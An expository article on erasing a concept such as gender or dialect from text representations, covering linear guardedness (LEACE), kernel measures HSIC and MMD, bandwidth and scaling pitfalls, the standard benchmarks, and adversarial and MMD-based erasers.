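# Removing a concept from text representations with kernel dependence measures and distribution matching

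## What would it mean to remove a concept fully?

Concept erasure alters the vectors that a language model produces for texts so that classifiers can no longer use them to predict a chosen attribute, while the other content of the vectors stays usable. The attribute is often demographic, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the dialect of its author. The usual motive is fairness. For example, an employer who sorts job applications by machine may want the model to have no access to gender. Researchers also erase a concept to measure how a model's behaviour changes without it. Early methods, from 2016 on, protected only against linear classifiers. A newer group of methods aims for full statistical independence between the vectors and the attribute. Some of these penalise a kernel-based measure of dependence during training, and others move the distributions of the different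 groups' vectors onto one another.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected short online biographies for *Bias in Bios* and illustrated them with an invented one, of a registered nurse called Nancy Lee. The first sentence gives her job. The rest says that she graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has worked in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. An encoder such as the language model BERT turns only this remaining text into a vector of 768 numbers, which is the representation X. A classifier can learn from many such vectors to predict the profession, which is the task label Y.

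A classifier can also learn to predict gender, the concept C. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks on BERT vectors of biographies and measured 99.4% accuracy on gender. A classifier trained to predict the concept is called a probe. Its accuracy is meaningful only relative to the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Chance is about 54% here because slightly more of the biographies describe men. Leakage is the amount by which the probe's accuracy exceeds chance.

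Deleting the words that directly reveal a concept does not fully remove it from the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from every biography. Their classifiers still recognised men and women of the same occupation at different rates, and these differences still correlated with the share of women in each occupation. For their neural network, the correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. They compare the deletion to a blind orchestra audition, where a curtain hides the candidates but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender.

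An eraser maps the vector X to a new vector Z that should carry no information about C. Post-hoc erasers modify finished representations without changing BERT, so they also work when nobody can retrain the encoder. A supervised eraser learns from both profession and gender labels, while an unsupervised one has only the gender labels and has to preserve any information that might be useful later. The utility of Z is the useful content that remains, usually measured by task accuracy.

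### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor computes a score b + w·z from the erased vector z. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of C achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any non-negative loss that is convex in the score, such as logistic loss. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this condition holds exactly when all classes have the same mean, that is, when E[Z | C = c] = E[Z] for every value c.

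To prove the first direction, suppose the class means are equal and take any linear predictor. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. Because the predictor is linear, the average score is the score of the class mean, which is the same for every class. A constant predictor that always outputs this score therefore does at least as well. For the converse, start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy (the logistic loss, extended to several classes) and add a linear term with small weights w. With two balanced classes whose means are μ₀ and μ₁, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (μ₀ − μ₁)/4 at w = 0. If the means differ, the gradient is nonzero, so some small w lowers the loss.

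Equal means also amount to zero covariance between every coordinate of Z and every class label, and this yields a formula for an eraser. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes

Z = X − W⁺PW(X − E[X]).

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that then covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of each vector that is correlated with the concept. Among all affine maps that achieve linear guardedness, this one moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. For a two-valued concept, it removes a single dimension out of the 768. On BERT vectors of biographies, logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

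An exact solution exists against linear predictors, and it takes little computation and loses little content. But it deals only with means, which describe little of a distribution.

### Equal means, different distributions

Suppose the representation is a single number x. Half of the texts belong to class A, where x follows the normal distribution N(0, 1), and half to class B, where x follows N(0, 4), with variance 4 and therefore twice the standard deviation. Because both means are zero, the theorem implies that the best linear predictor under logistic loss is constant. It gives every text a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. LEACE would leave these data unchanged because x has no covariance with the class label.

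Yet x still carries considerable information about the class. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class B at a given x are (3/8)x² − ln 2, which is positive when |x| exceeds about 1.36. A classifier that guesses B outside this range and A inside it correctly classifies 82.6% of class A and 49.7% of class B, or about 66% overall. No classifier can do better on these data. A small neural network would learn this rule quickly, as would logistic regression given x² as an additional input.

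Even a single threshold can beat chance. Guessing B whenever x is above 1.36 and A otherwise is right for 91.3% of class A and 24.8% of class B, about 58% overall, and this rule is a linear classifier in the ordinary sense. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns loss rather than accuracy. A logistic model with the score x − 1.36 makes the same guesses, but it gives the correct class a low probability for most of class B. By Jensen's inequality, its expected loss is at least 0.91, compared with 0.693 for the constant predictor. Training on logistic loss would therefore not produce this classifier, but a direct search over thresholds would find it. A linear classifier with 58% accuracy on a balanced concept thus does not prove that linear erasure has failed.

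Real representations can still differ in this way after their means agree. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), the basic limit of linear erasers is that a nonlinear probe can readily recover the attribute from the vectors they have treated.

### Independence as the goal

The obvious fix is to require the whole distribution to match, not just the mean. Z and C are statistically independent when the distribution of Z among texts with C = c, called the class-conditional distribution for c, is the same for every c. Bayes' rule then gives P(C = c | Z = z) = P(C = c) at every point z, so the erased vector of a biography gives no information about gender. No classifier can predict gender from Z more accurately than by always guessing the most common class, whatever its type or the loss it minimises. The same is true of any later model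 that takes only Z as input.

The distributions have to match across all coordinates jointly. Suppose two coordinates each follow N(0, 1) for both genders, but rise and fall together for women and move in opposite directions for men. A probe can't predict gender from either coordinate alone, but it can do so well from their product. A 768-dimensional representation can contain many such patterns, and a method that matched means and variances one coordinate at a time would miss them all. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), both computed with kernels, each reduce the joint comparison to a single number that training can push towards zero.

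Independence also requires more than making the concept hard to find. An invertible eraser removes nothing, even if a new probe does badly on Z, because anyone who knows the eraser can turn Z back into X and run the original probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) similarly argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that shuffling the two groups together is not enough, because a deterministic shuffle may be reversible, and that only matching the groups' distributions counts as erasure.

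Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can edit X to stop a general nonlinear adversary from recovering the concept without also destroying useful content, unless they know in detail the process that generated the data. In the worst case, they note, X could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the cipher to know what to remove. BERT presumably does not encrypt gender, but the argument is still a reason to treat independence as something a method approaches on given data, and not to expect a general guarantee like LEACE's.

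### The constant map

Independence from the concept is not enough, because an eraser can achieve it by discarding everything. If it maps every biography to the same vector, such as all zeros, the class-conditional distributions are identical and every probe for the concept falls to chance, but so does every profession classifier. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, points out that infinitely many maps satisfy the independence condition, including constant maps, so any workable method needs a joint objective that also rewards preserving other content.

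In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the eraser replaces x by its sign. Both classes are symmetric around zero, so the result is +1 half of the time in each and is independent of the class. If the task depended on the sign of x, this eraser would preserve everything the task needs, while the constant map would preserve nothing. Both get a perfect score on a measure of dependence, so optimising that measure alone would not favour the better eraser.

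The methods differ in their choice of the second term. Simai and colleagues want the representation that shares the most information with X among all those independent of C. Equivalently, Z and the concept label together should be enough to reconstruct X, so their eraser trains a decoder to do this. Akbari and colleagues reward dependence between Z and the original vectors, and between Z and the task labels where these exist. Saillenfest and Lemberger restrict the eraser to orthogonal projections of a fixed rank, which rules out constant maps. Each choice determines which content the eraser tries to keep, and this accounts for much of the difference in reported utility.

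### The benchmarks

The same few datasets recur in nearly all of this work.

| Benchmark | Size | Concept and chance level | Task and chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 397,340 biographies | gender, about 54% | profession (28 classes), about 30% |
| DIAL-Sentiment | about 176,000 tweets in the balanced version | dialect, 50% or 63.1% | happy or sad, 50% or 54.6% |
| DIAL-Mention | about 176,000 tweets | dialect, 50% | mentions another user or not, 50% |
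| GloVe | 21,996 words | gender (3 classes), 33.3% | none |

De-Arteaga and colleagues took the biographies from a public archive of web pages and inferred a binary gender from the pronouns, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The number of biographies per profession varies widely, from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The full original dataset is no longer public. Saillenfest and Lemberger use a later copy of 399,423 biographies, which they describe as about 98% of the original, although the total published in 2019 was slightly smaller than this copy.

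The two DIAL tasks go back to *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg drew 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets from an existing corpus of 59.2 million. They labelled sentiment by the emojis in a tweet and then deleted the emojis. For the mention task, they deleted the user names that would have revealed the answer. Papers call the concept "race", but the labels are predictions, not self-reports. They sort tweets into African-American English and Standard American English based on a user's location and choice of words, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only those with a confidence above 80%. They use the two dialects as proxies for Black and white users, and note that this is an extreme case, in which the language predicts the attribute very well. An eraser that succeeds on DIAL has removed dialect, but we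 can't tell from these labels whether it has removed race.

DIAL-Sentiment has two versions. Saillenfest and Lemberger use a balanced one, while Akbari and colleagues use one with 63.07% Standard American English and 54.57% happy tweets. If a probe predicts dialect with 63% accuracy, that means complete erasure in the second version but 13 points of leakage in the first. Printed chance levels also need checking, because Saillenfest and Lemberger list 33.3% for sentiment on DIAL, which cannot be right for a balanced label with two values.

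GloVe, which is older and simpler than BERT, gives each word a fixed vector. The benchmark sorts frequent words into male-biased, female-biased and neutral, according to how far each vector points along a "gender direction" computed from pairs of gendered words. The labels therefore come from the vectors themselves, and a probe can predict them with 100% accuracy before erasure. There is no task label, so researchers judge utility by whether words keep their neighbours and whether similarities between words still agree with human ratings.

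### The shared metrics

The main measure of erasure is probe accuracy, which is how well a nonlinear classifier trained on Z predicts C on fresh examples, compared with chance. It doesn't give an upper bound on how well C can be predicted from Z, since a better probe might do better, and the effort put into finding a strong probe differs a good deal between papers.

Minimum description length (MDL) also accounts for how hard it is for the probe to learn the concept. It counts the bits needed to send the concept labels to somebody who already has the representations, including the bits needed to learn the predictor, so higher values suggest better erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger report just 2.7 kilobits for gender in the original BERT vectors.

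The other two metrics are computed from the predictions Ŷ of a task classifier trained on the representations. Demographic parity compares how often the classifier predicts each label y in the two groups, through the difference |P(Ŷ = y | C = 0) − P(Ŷ = y | C = 1)|. If Z is independent of C, this difference is zero for every classifier that uses only Z. Saillenfest and Lemberger sum the differences over all labels, while Akbari and colleagues average them. For BERT vectors of biographies before erasure, Saillenfest and Lemberger report 0.57 and Akbari and colleagues report 0.0204. These results agree, since multiplying 0.0204 by the 28 professions gives about 0.57.

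The true-positive-rate (TPR) gap is the difference in how often the classifier correctly labels women and men in the same profession, such as female and male nurses. Papers usually report the root mean square of this difference over all professions. Belrose and colleagues found that linear erasure with LEACE cut it from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, it rose to 0.158, with accuracy up slightly at 78.1%. The gap can return because LEACE equalises the average vectors of men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap depends on differences within each profession. For the same reason, even making the vectors fully independent of gender does not guarantee a gap of zero.

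## How do HSIC and MMD measure dependence?

Linear guardedness means zero covariance between the erased vector Z and the concept labels. HSIC and MMD extend this idea to nonlinear functions of Z. The one-hot vector e_C represents the label, with a 1 in the position of the text's class and 0 everywhere else. For directions u and v of length 1, the covariance between u·Z and v·e_C measures how strongly a linear function of Z varies with a linear function of the label. The largest covariance over all u and v is the largest singular value of the cross-covariance matrix between Z and e_C. Akbari and colleagues measure linear dependence by the sum of all the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This sum is zero exactly when all classes have the same mean vector.

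This measure is zero if class A follows N(0, 1) and class B follows N(0, 4), because both have mean zero. But z² averages 1 in class A and 4 in class B, so with balanced classes its covariance with the indicator of class B is 0.75. A measure that included z² as well as z would detect the difference, but it is difficult to decide which functions to include.

### Which functions to compare

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from the classical theorem that two distributions are equal exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. The theorem can't be applied directly to finite samples, because some continuous function equals 1 at every sampled point of class A and −1 at every sampled point of class B, even if both samples come from the same distribution. A workable set of functions has to be rich enough to detect any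 difference between the distributions, but restricted enough that sample averages converge quickly.

Kernels provide such a set. The Gaussian kernel

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. It equals an inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩, where φ maps each vector to a list of infinitely many features. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel contains the functions that are linear in these features, f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩. Weighted sums of Gaussian bumps are examples. They can be highly nonlinear in z itself.

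The function f must have norm at most 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its values at two points then differ by at most ‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖, which is √(2 − 2k(z, z′)). If the points are a tenth of a bandwidth apart, the values can differ by at most about 0.1. The norm limit rules out a function that jumps from 1 to −1 between neighbouring points, because its norm is much larger than 1.

### Mean embeddings and MMD

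The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(Z)] for Z drawn from P. It is also a function whose value at t, μ_P(t) = E[k(Z, t)], is the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. The average of any RKHS function f under P is its inner product with μ_P, E[f(Z)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩.

The maximum mean discrepancy between P and Q is the largest difference in averages that a function of norm at most 1 can achieve:

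MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]).

The difference in brackets is ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. An inner product with a fixed vector is largest when f points in the same direction as that vector, so the maximum is simply ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. No search over functions is necessary. Expanding the square gives

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. Squared MMD is thus the average similarity within each distribution, added up, minus twice the average similarity between them.

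The function that attains the maximum, called the witness function, is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q. With bandwidth 1, the mean embedding of N(0, 1) is exp(−t²/4)/√2 and that of N(0, 4) is exp(−t²/10)/√5. Their difference is positive near zero, where class A is denser, and negative beyond |t| ≈ 1.75. This threshold differs from that of the best classifier for these data, 1.36, because the kernel smooths both distributions before comparing them.

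The size of the discrepancy also has a simple formula here. If the difference between two draws follows N(0, s²), their average similarity under the Gaussian kernel is 1/√(1 + s²/σ²). The variance s² is 2 for two draws from class A, 8 for two from class B and 5 for one from each. With σ = 1, squared MMD is therefore

1/√3 + 1/√9 − 2/√6 ≈ 0.577 + 0.333 − 0.816 ≈ 0.094.

A linear kernel, k(z, z′) = z·z′, would give the squared distance between the two means, which is zero.

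### The cross-covariance operator and HSIC

MMD compares two distributions. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, measures dependence between two variables of any kind. It needs a second kernel l with its own features ψ for the concept. The cross-covariance operator is

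T = E[(φ(Z) − μ_Z) ⊗ (ψ(C) − μ_C)],

where μ_Z and μ_C are the mean embeddings of the two variables and ⊗ is the outer product. If both feature spaces were finite, T would be an ordinary cross-covariance matrix between the features of Z and those of C. For any function f of the vector and g of the concept in the two RKHSs, the covariance between f(Z) and g(C) is ⟨f, T g⟩, so the largest singular value of T is the largest covariance between two functions of norm 1.

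HSIC is the sum of the squared singular values of T, or its squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm, so several separate patterns of dependence can contribute to it at once. For a concept with two values, the sum has only one nonzero term because the centred label can vary in only one direction. HSIC is also the squared MMD between the joint distribution of Z and C and the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginals.

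### When zero means independence

A squared MMD of zero proves that two distributions are equal only if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that no two different distributions have the same mean embedding. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the means. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it compares the means and variances. Gretton and colleagues note in the 2012 paper that this second kernel cannot separate two distributions that differ only in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy their tails are.

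Gretton and colleagues prove this property for kernels whose RKHS can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region to within any ε > 0. If the mean embeddings agree, every function in the RKHS has the same average under both distributions. Every continuous function is within ε of one of these functions, so its two averages differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two averages are equal, and the classical theorem then implies that the distributions are equal.

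The Gaussian kernel is characteristic on the whole space, and a Fourier argument explains why. The kernel can be written as the average of cos(ω·(z − z′)) over random frequencies ω drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate. Substituting this into the formula for squared MMD turns it into an average, over the same frequencies, of

|E_P[exp(iω·Z)] − E_Q[exp(iω·Z)]|².

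These expectations are the Fourier transforms of the two distributions, and each transform completely determines its distribution. So if P and Q differ, their transforms differ over some range of frequencies. The normal distribution gives every range some weight, so the average is positive.

However, the weight on some frequencies can be very small. A wide bandwidth concentrates the weight on frequencies near zero, which capture only coarse differences between distributions. With a characteristic kernel, a value of exactly zero guarantees that the distributions are equal, but a value close to zero puts little limit on how large the difference can be. The guarantee also applies to the whole population of texts, not to a sample.

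### Estimating the two measures from texts

Suppose a sample contains m erased vectors a₁, …, a_m from one class and n vectors b₁, …, b_n from the other. The unbiased estimator of squared MMD replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²_u = 1/(m(m − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(a_i, a_j) + 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(b_i, b_j) − 2/(mn) · Σ_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j).

The first two sums leave out each vector's similarity to itself, which is always 1 under a Gaussian kernel and would make each class look more compact than it is. Because the estimator is unbiased, it is sometimes negative when the distributions are equal or nearly equal.

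Keeping the self-pairs gives a biased estimator that is never negative. The bias matters in small samples. If both classes follow N(0, 1) and the sample has ten texts from each, the biased estimate averages (1/10 + 1/10)(1 − 0.577), or about 0.085, which is nearly as large as the true squared MMD of 0.094 between N(0, 1) and N(0, 4). With a thousand texts per class, the average falls to about 0.0008.

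The usual estimator of HSIC from n texts, with both classes pooled, is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

K is an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity k(z_i, z_j) between two erased vectors. L holds the similarities between the concept labels. With one-hot labels and the ordinary inner product, an entry of L is 1 if the two texts share a class and 0 otherwise. H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centring matrix, where I is the identity and 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages, as covariance subtracts the means. The trace is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of K and HLH.

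With two equally large classes, each entry of HLH is ½ for a pair of texts from the same class and −½ for a pair from different classes. The estimate is then the total similarity within classes minus the total similarity between classes, all divided by 2n². To lower it, an eraser has to bring the similarity between women's and men's biographies closer to the similarity within each group.

This estimator includes the self-pairs, so it too is positive on average when Z and C are independent. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) provided a test of whether an observed HSIC is larger than chance would produce, and applied it to text as well as numerical data.

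Neither measure requires an estimate of the probability density, which would be impractical to obtain for vectors with hundreds of coordinates. In their 2012 experiments, Gretton and colleagues used MMD tests to compare gene-expression profiles from healthy and tumour tissue, with 12,600 dimensions and samples of only 25. The two most sensitive versions detected the difference in about 99% of repetitions, so MMD can work with far more dimensions than examples. However, the tissues may have differed strongly, and an eraser has to detect whatever weak differences remain late in training.

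### How HSIC and MMD are related

For a discrete concept with one-hot labels, HSIC reduces to distances between mean embeddings. Let p_c be the share of texts in class c, μ_c the mean embedding of that class and μ the mean embedding of all texts together. The part of the cross-covariance operator T that belongs to class c is the covariance between φ(Z) and the indicator of the class:

E[φ(Z) · 1(C = c)] − p_c μ = p_c μ_c − p_c μ = p_c(μ_c − μ).

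Adding up the squared norms gives

HSIC = Σ_c p_c² ‖μ_c − μ‖².

With a characteristic kernel on Z, HSIC is zero only if Z has the same distribution within every class as it does overall, which means that Z and the label are independent. The choice of label kernel hardly matters. A Gaussian kernel on one-hot labels would give the same value for every pair of different classes, so after centring it would only multiply HSIC by a constant.

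Now take two classes with shares p and 1 − p. The overall embedding μ lies on the line between μ₁ and μ₀, so μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) and μ₀ − μ = −p(μ₁ − μ₀). Both terms of the sum then equal p²(1 − p)² times squared MMD, and

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

For balanced classes, the factor is 0.125, so the HSIC of the two-Gaussian example is about 0.012. The identity also holds exactly in a sample with the observed class shares and the biased estimator of squared MMD.

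The factor shrinks quickly as the classes become unequal. For a 90/10 split it is about 0.016, nearly eight times smaller than for an even split with the same distance between the two distributions. The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, with factors of 0.124 for gender in Bias in Bios and 0.109 for dialect in the unbalanced version of DIAL-Sentiment. With two classes, the factor is constant for a given dataset, so a larger penalty weight in training can also compensate for it.

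When a concept has more than two values, no single weight relates HSIC to the squared MMD between groups. Suppose three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the texts, and one differs from the other two, which share a distribution. If the differing group is a large one, HSIC is 0.104 times the squared MMD between it and the others. If it is the small one, HSIC is only 0.012 times that squared MMD. Training an eraser on HSIC therefore puts nearly nine times less weight on hiding the small group, which may be the one that most needs protection. Saillenfest and Lemberger instead sum the squared MMD over all pairs of classes without weighting by size. This treats rare groups equally, but the distance estimates are noisier for groups with few examples.

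### Shrinking the vectors lowers the penalty

HSIC and MMD with a fixed bandwidth have a flaw that an eraser can exploit. Multiply all the data in the two-Gaussian example by 0.1 and leave σ at 1. The variances of the differences fall from 2, 8 and 5 to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.05, and squared MMD becomes

1/√1.02 + 1/√1.08 − 2/√1.05 ≈ 0.0006.

An eraser that divides the data by 10 lowers HSIC from 0.012 to less than 0.0001. It removes no information, because multiplying by 10 restores the original data, and any classifier then works as well as before.

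This happens because all the vectors now lie within a small fraction of a bandwidth of one another, so every similarity is close to 1 and the kernel values barely differ between classes. Simai and colleagues prove that for any dependent pair of variables, shrinking one of them at a fixed Gaussian bandwidth makes HSIC approach zero without changing their mutual information. They use this to argue against using HSIC to measure the content an eraser preserves, but the argument applies equally to using HSIC as a penalty.

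A neural network can shrink its output by reducing the weights of its last layer. A second objective that rewards useful content may not prevent this, because a decoder or task classifier can scale its input back up. The penalty would then fall during training with no change in what a probe can recover.

Erasers therefore control the scale of Z, adapt the bandwidth to it, or both. Simai and colleagues rescale each vector to length 1 before computing HSIC, and they recalculate the bandwidth for every batch of training examples. Akbari and colleagues address the opposite distortion. Their objective also rewards dependence on the original vectors, and an eraser could inflate that dependence by changing the scale. They found that rescaling each vector separately worked better than rescaling each coordinate to unit variance. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, the eraser is an orthogonal projection,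 which cannot shrink the dimensions it keeps.

Rescaling each vector also makes the penalty insensitive to any class information in the vector's length. In the one-dimensional example, dividing x by its absolute value leaves only its sign, which is independent of the class. The penalty would be exactly zero, yet a probe trained on the original x could still predict the class better than chance. The eraser therefore has to output the rescaled vector as well as use it in the penalty.

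An adaptive bandwidth prevents uniform rescaling from lowering MMD, because σ shrinks by the same factor as the data and every similarity stays the same. An eraser can still lower MMD by adding noise. Suppose it adds a second coordinate, independent of the class, with a standard deviation of 10. Distances now depend mostly on this coordinate, so a bandwidth equal to the median distance rises to almost 10. Squared MMD falls below 0.0004, although x is unchanged. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance would prevent this particular failure.

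### Choosing the bandwidth

Even without a deliberate attempt to exploit it, the bandwidth determines which differences count. If it is very small, each vector resembles only itself. If it is very large, all vectors look alike. Squared MMD goes to zero at both extremes, as these values for N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) illustrate:

| Bandwidth σ | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.094 |
| 1.4 (median heuristic) | 0.086 |
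| 2.2 (mean heuristic) | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0006 |

The median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between vectors in the pooled sample. Gretton and colleagues adopted it in 2012 as a compromise between a very small and a very large σ, and called the best choice an open question. Simai and colleagues and Akbari and colleagues both use the heuristic. Simai and colleagues also keep σ from falling below 0.05, so that the kernel doesn't degenerate when the vectors crowd together. Once the median distance is below this limit, the bandwidth is fixed again, and shrinking the vectors further would lower the measured value.

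Saillenfest and Lemberger use the mean heuristic to set the bandwidth σ. They describe σ as the mean pairwise distance, but their formula sets σ² to the mean of the squared distances, which gives a somewhat larger value. To depend less on any one choice, they add up five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of ⅛, ¼, ½, 1 and 2 times this value. In the two-Gaussian example, the five kernels give squared MMDs between 0.010 and 0.093, and the largest comes from the kernel with half the heuristic bandwidth. The mixture thus compensates for a heuristic that is off by a factor of two. A single kernel gave them results of comparable quality on real data, and using more than two brought only marginal gains.

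A narrow kernel makes the witness functions more flexible. According to Akbari and colleagues, the penalty then responds to finer patterns, including accidental ones in the training sample, and erasure becomes more aggressive. Their results changed little over a broad range of bandwidths. Comparing bandwidths across papers takes care, because some authors divide the squared distance by σ² and others by 2σ².

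### Making the computation affordable

Both estimators compare every vector with every other, so computation and memory use grow with the square of the sample size. Simai and colleagues train on batches of 16,384 texts. One kernel matrix for such a batch has about 270 million entries and takes up about 1 GiB of memory, and centring and computing gradients require further copies. Smaller batches need less computation and memory but give noisier estimates. Gretton and colleagues also describe an MMD statistic that uses each example only once, so computation grows linearly with the sample size, but it needs many more examples to be as reliable.

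Random Fourier features, a technique that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007, avoid the matrix altogether. They rely on the fact that the Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines over random frequencies. Draw D frequencies ω₁, …, ω_D from the normal distribution described above, together with D random phases β₁, …, β_D between 0 and 2π, and compute the features

√(2/D) · cos(ω_j·z + β_j).

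The inner product of two such feature vectors approximates k(z, z′), with an error proportional to 1/√D. HSIC then becomes the sum of the squared entries of an ordinary covariance matrix between the D features and the one-hot labels. For a fixed D, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of texts. Terms that compare Z with another high-dimensional vector need random features for both vectors, and Akbari and colleagues give the amount of computation as proportional to N·D² for N texts.

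A fixed, finite set of frequencies does not give a characteristic kernel, because two distributions can differ only at frequencies outside the set. In practice, the approximation seems to do little harm. Simai and colleagues trained the same eraser with exact and approximate HSIC on three datasets and at three batch sizes. Utility minus leakage differed by at most 1.9 percentage points at any matched setting, and neither version was consistently better. At the largest batch size, the exact version was eight times slower. Akbari and colleagues found that random features on the full dataset consistently outperformed exact kernels on batches small enough to fit in memory, so the approximation error apparently mattered less than the noise from small batches.

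The Nyström approximation instead takes its features from the data. It selects r of the N vectors as landmarks and computes two matrices, the N × r matrix K_Nr of similarities between all vectors and the landmarks, and the r × r matrix K_rr of similarities among the landmarks. The full kernel matrix is approximately K_Nr K_rr⁻¹ K_Nrᵀ. The approximation works well when a few landmarks represent the data well, but it can lose differences between vectors that are far from every landmark. Akbari and colleagues mention both approximations and use random Fourier features in their experiments, with 2,500 or 6,000 features at first and 1,500 later, once the vectors have fewer dimensions.

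## How were these penalties first used to hide an attribute?

The main alternative to a kernel penalty is adversarial training. An encoder and a task classifier learn to predict the task label Y, while another network, the adversary, learns to predict the concept C from the encoder's output Z. If L_Y is the task loss and L_C the adversary's loss, then

- the encoder and the task classifier minimise L_Y − λL_C
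- the adversary minimises L_C.

The adversary's updates lower L_C and the encoder's updates raise it. A gradient-reversal layer between the two networks lets both train in the same pass. It sends Z to the adversary unchanged and multiplies the gradients returning to the encoder by −λ.

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg tested whether adversarial training removes dialect from vector representations of tweets. Their encoder, a small recurrent network, learned to predict sentiment on balanced data in which dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated. Without an adversary, a probe still recovered dialect from the encoder's vectors with 64.5% accuracy. When they added an adversary, its accuracy soon settled at around 50%, which looked like complete removal. They then took the encoder after 50 passes through the data, when the adversary scored 49.0%, and trained a new classifier of the same architecture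 on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen.

New classifiers trained on 90% of the encoder's training tweets still recovered the attribute in the remaining 10%, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3% depending on the task and attribute, so the leak was not simply due to overfitting by the encoder. Rare words may explain part of it, because tweets whose dialect the classifiers consistently identified correctly contained rarer words, for which the encoder had received few updates. A larger adversary did not help with dialect and sentiment. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task at all.

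In principle, training against a perfect adversary would be enough to remove a concept like dialect. A perfect adversary would predict the probability P(C = c | Z), and it could do no better than a constant guess only if this probability were the same for every Z, which would make C and Z independent. In practice, the adversary is a network that is still being trained, on vectors that keep changing. When it scores 50%, either the concept is gone or the adversary has failed to find it, and the training curves look the same in both cases.

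### Solving for the adversary

MMD also contains an adversary, the witness function, whose averages differ most between the two classes. Because this function has a formula, every training step can use the best one for the current batch, without training a second network alongside the encoder. However, a neural probe may later exploit a difference that the kernel weighted lightly.

Yujia Li, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel attached an MMD penalty to an ordinary neural network in 2014. A year later they and two co-authors built it into an autoencoder, as Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, describe. The encoder turns each example into a normal distribution q(Z | X, C), and a decoder reconstructs X from a random draw of Z together with the concept label. In the basic model, without task labels, training with the penalty maximises

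"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" (Louizos et al., 2016) hides a binary attribute C by adding a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty to a variational autoencoder. The model encodes an input X as a representation Z and is trained to maximize E[log p(X | Z, C)] − KL(q(Z | X, C) ‖ p(Z)) − β · MMD²(Z given C = 0, Z given C = 1). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of X from Z and C. Because the decoder receives C directly, Z does not need to encode it. The second term keeps the distribution of Z close to the prior p(Z), and the third penalizes differences between the distributions of Z in the two groups, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

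The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, keeps q close to a standard normal distribution p(Z), which penalizes any information stored in Z. Because the decoder already receives C, storing the concept in Z would increase this penalty without improving the reconstruction.

These two terms already discourage leakage but do not prevent it. Louizos and colleagues mostly used a supervised version, which adds a reward for predicting Y from Z and a second layer of latent variables for the variation that Y does not explain. If Y is correlated with C, this reward can cause Z to encode the concept again, so they added the MMD term to counter that. They trained all parts jointly. With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty is meant to make Z fully independent of C. For a concept with more than two values, it compares each class with all examples pooled.

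One of their experiments used the text of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, represented as counts of words and word pairs. The concept was the product category and the task was to predict sentiment. Each test used a pair of categories, with sentiment labels available for only one of them. Sentiment accuracy averaged 78.4% over the twelve ordered pairs, compared with 76.3% for an adversarially trained network.

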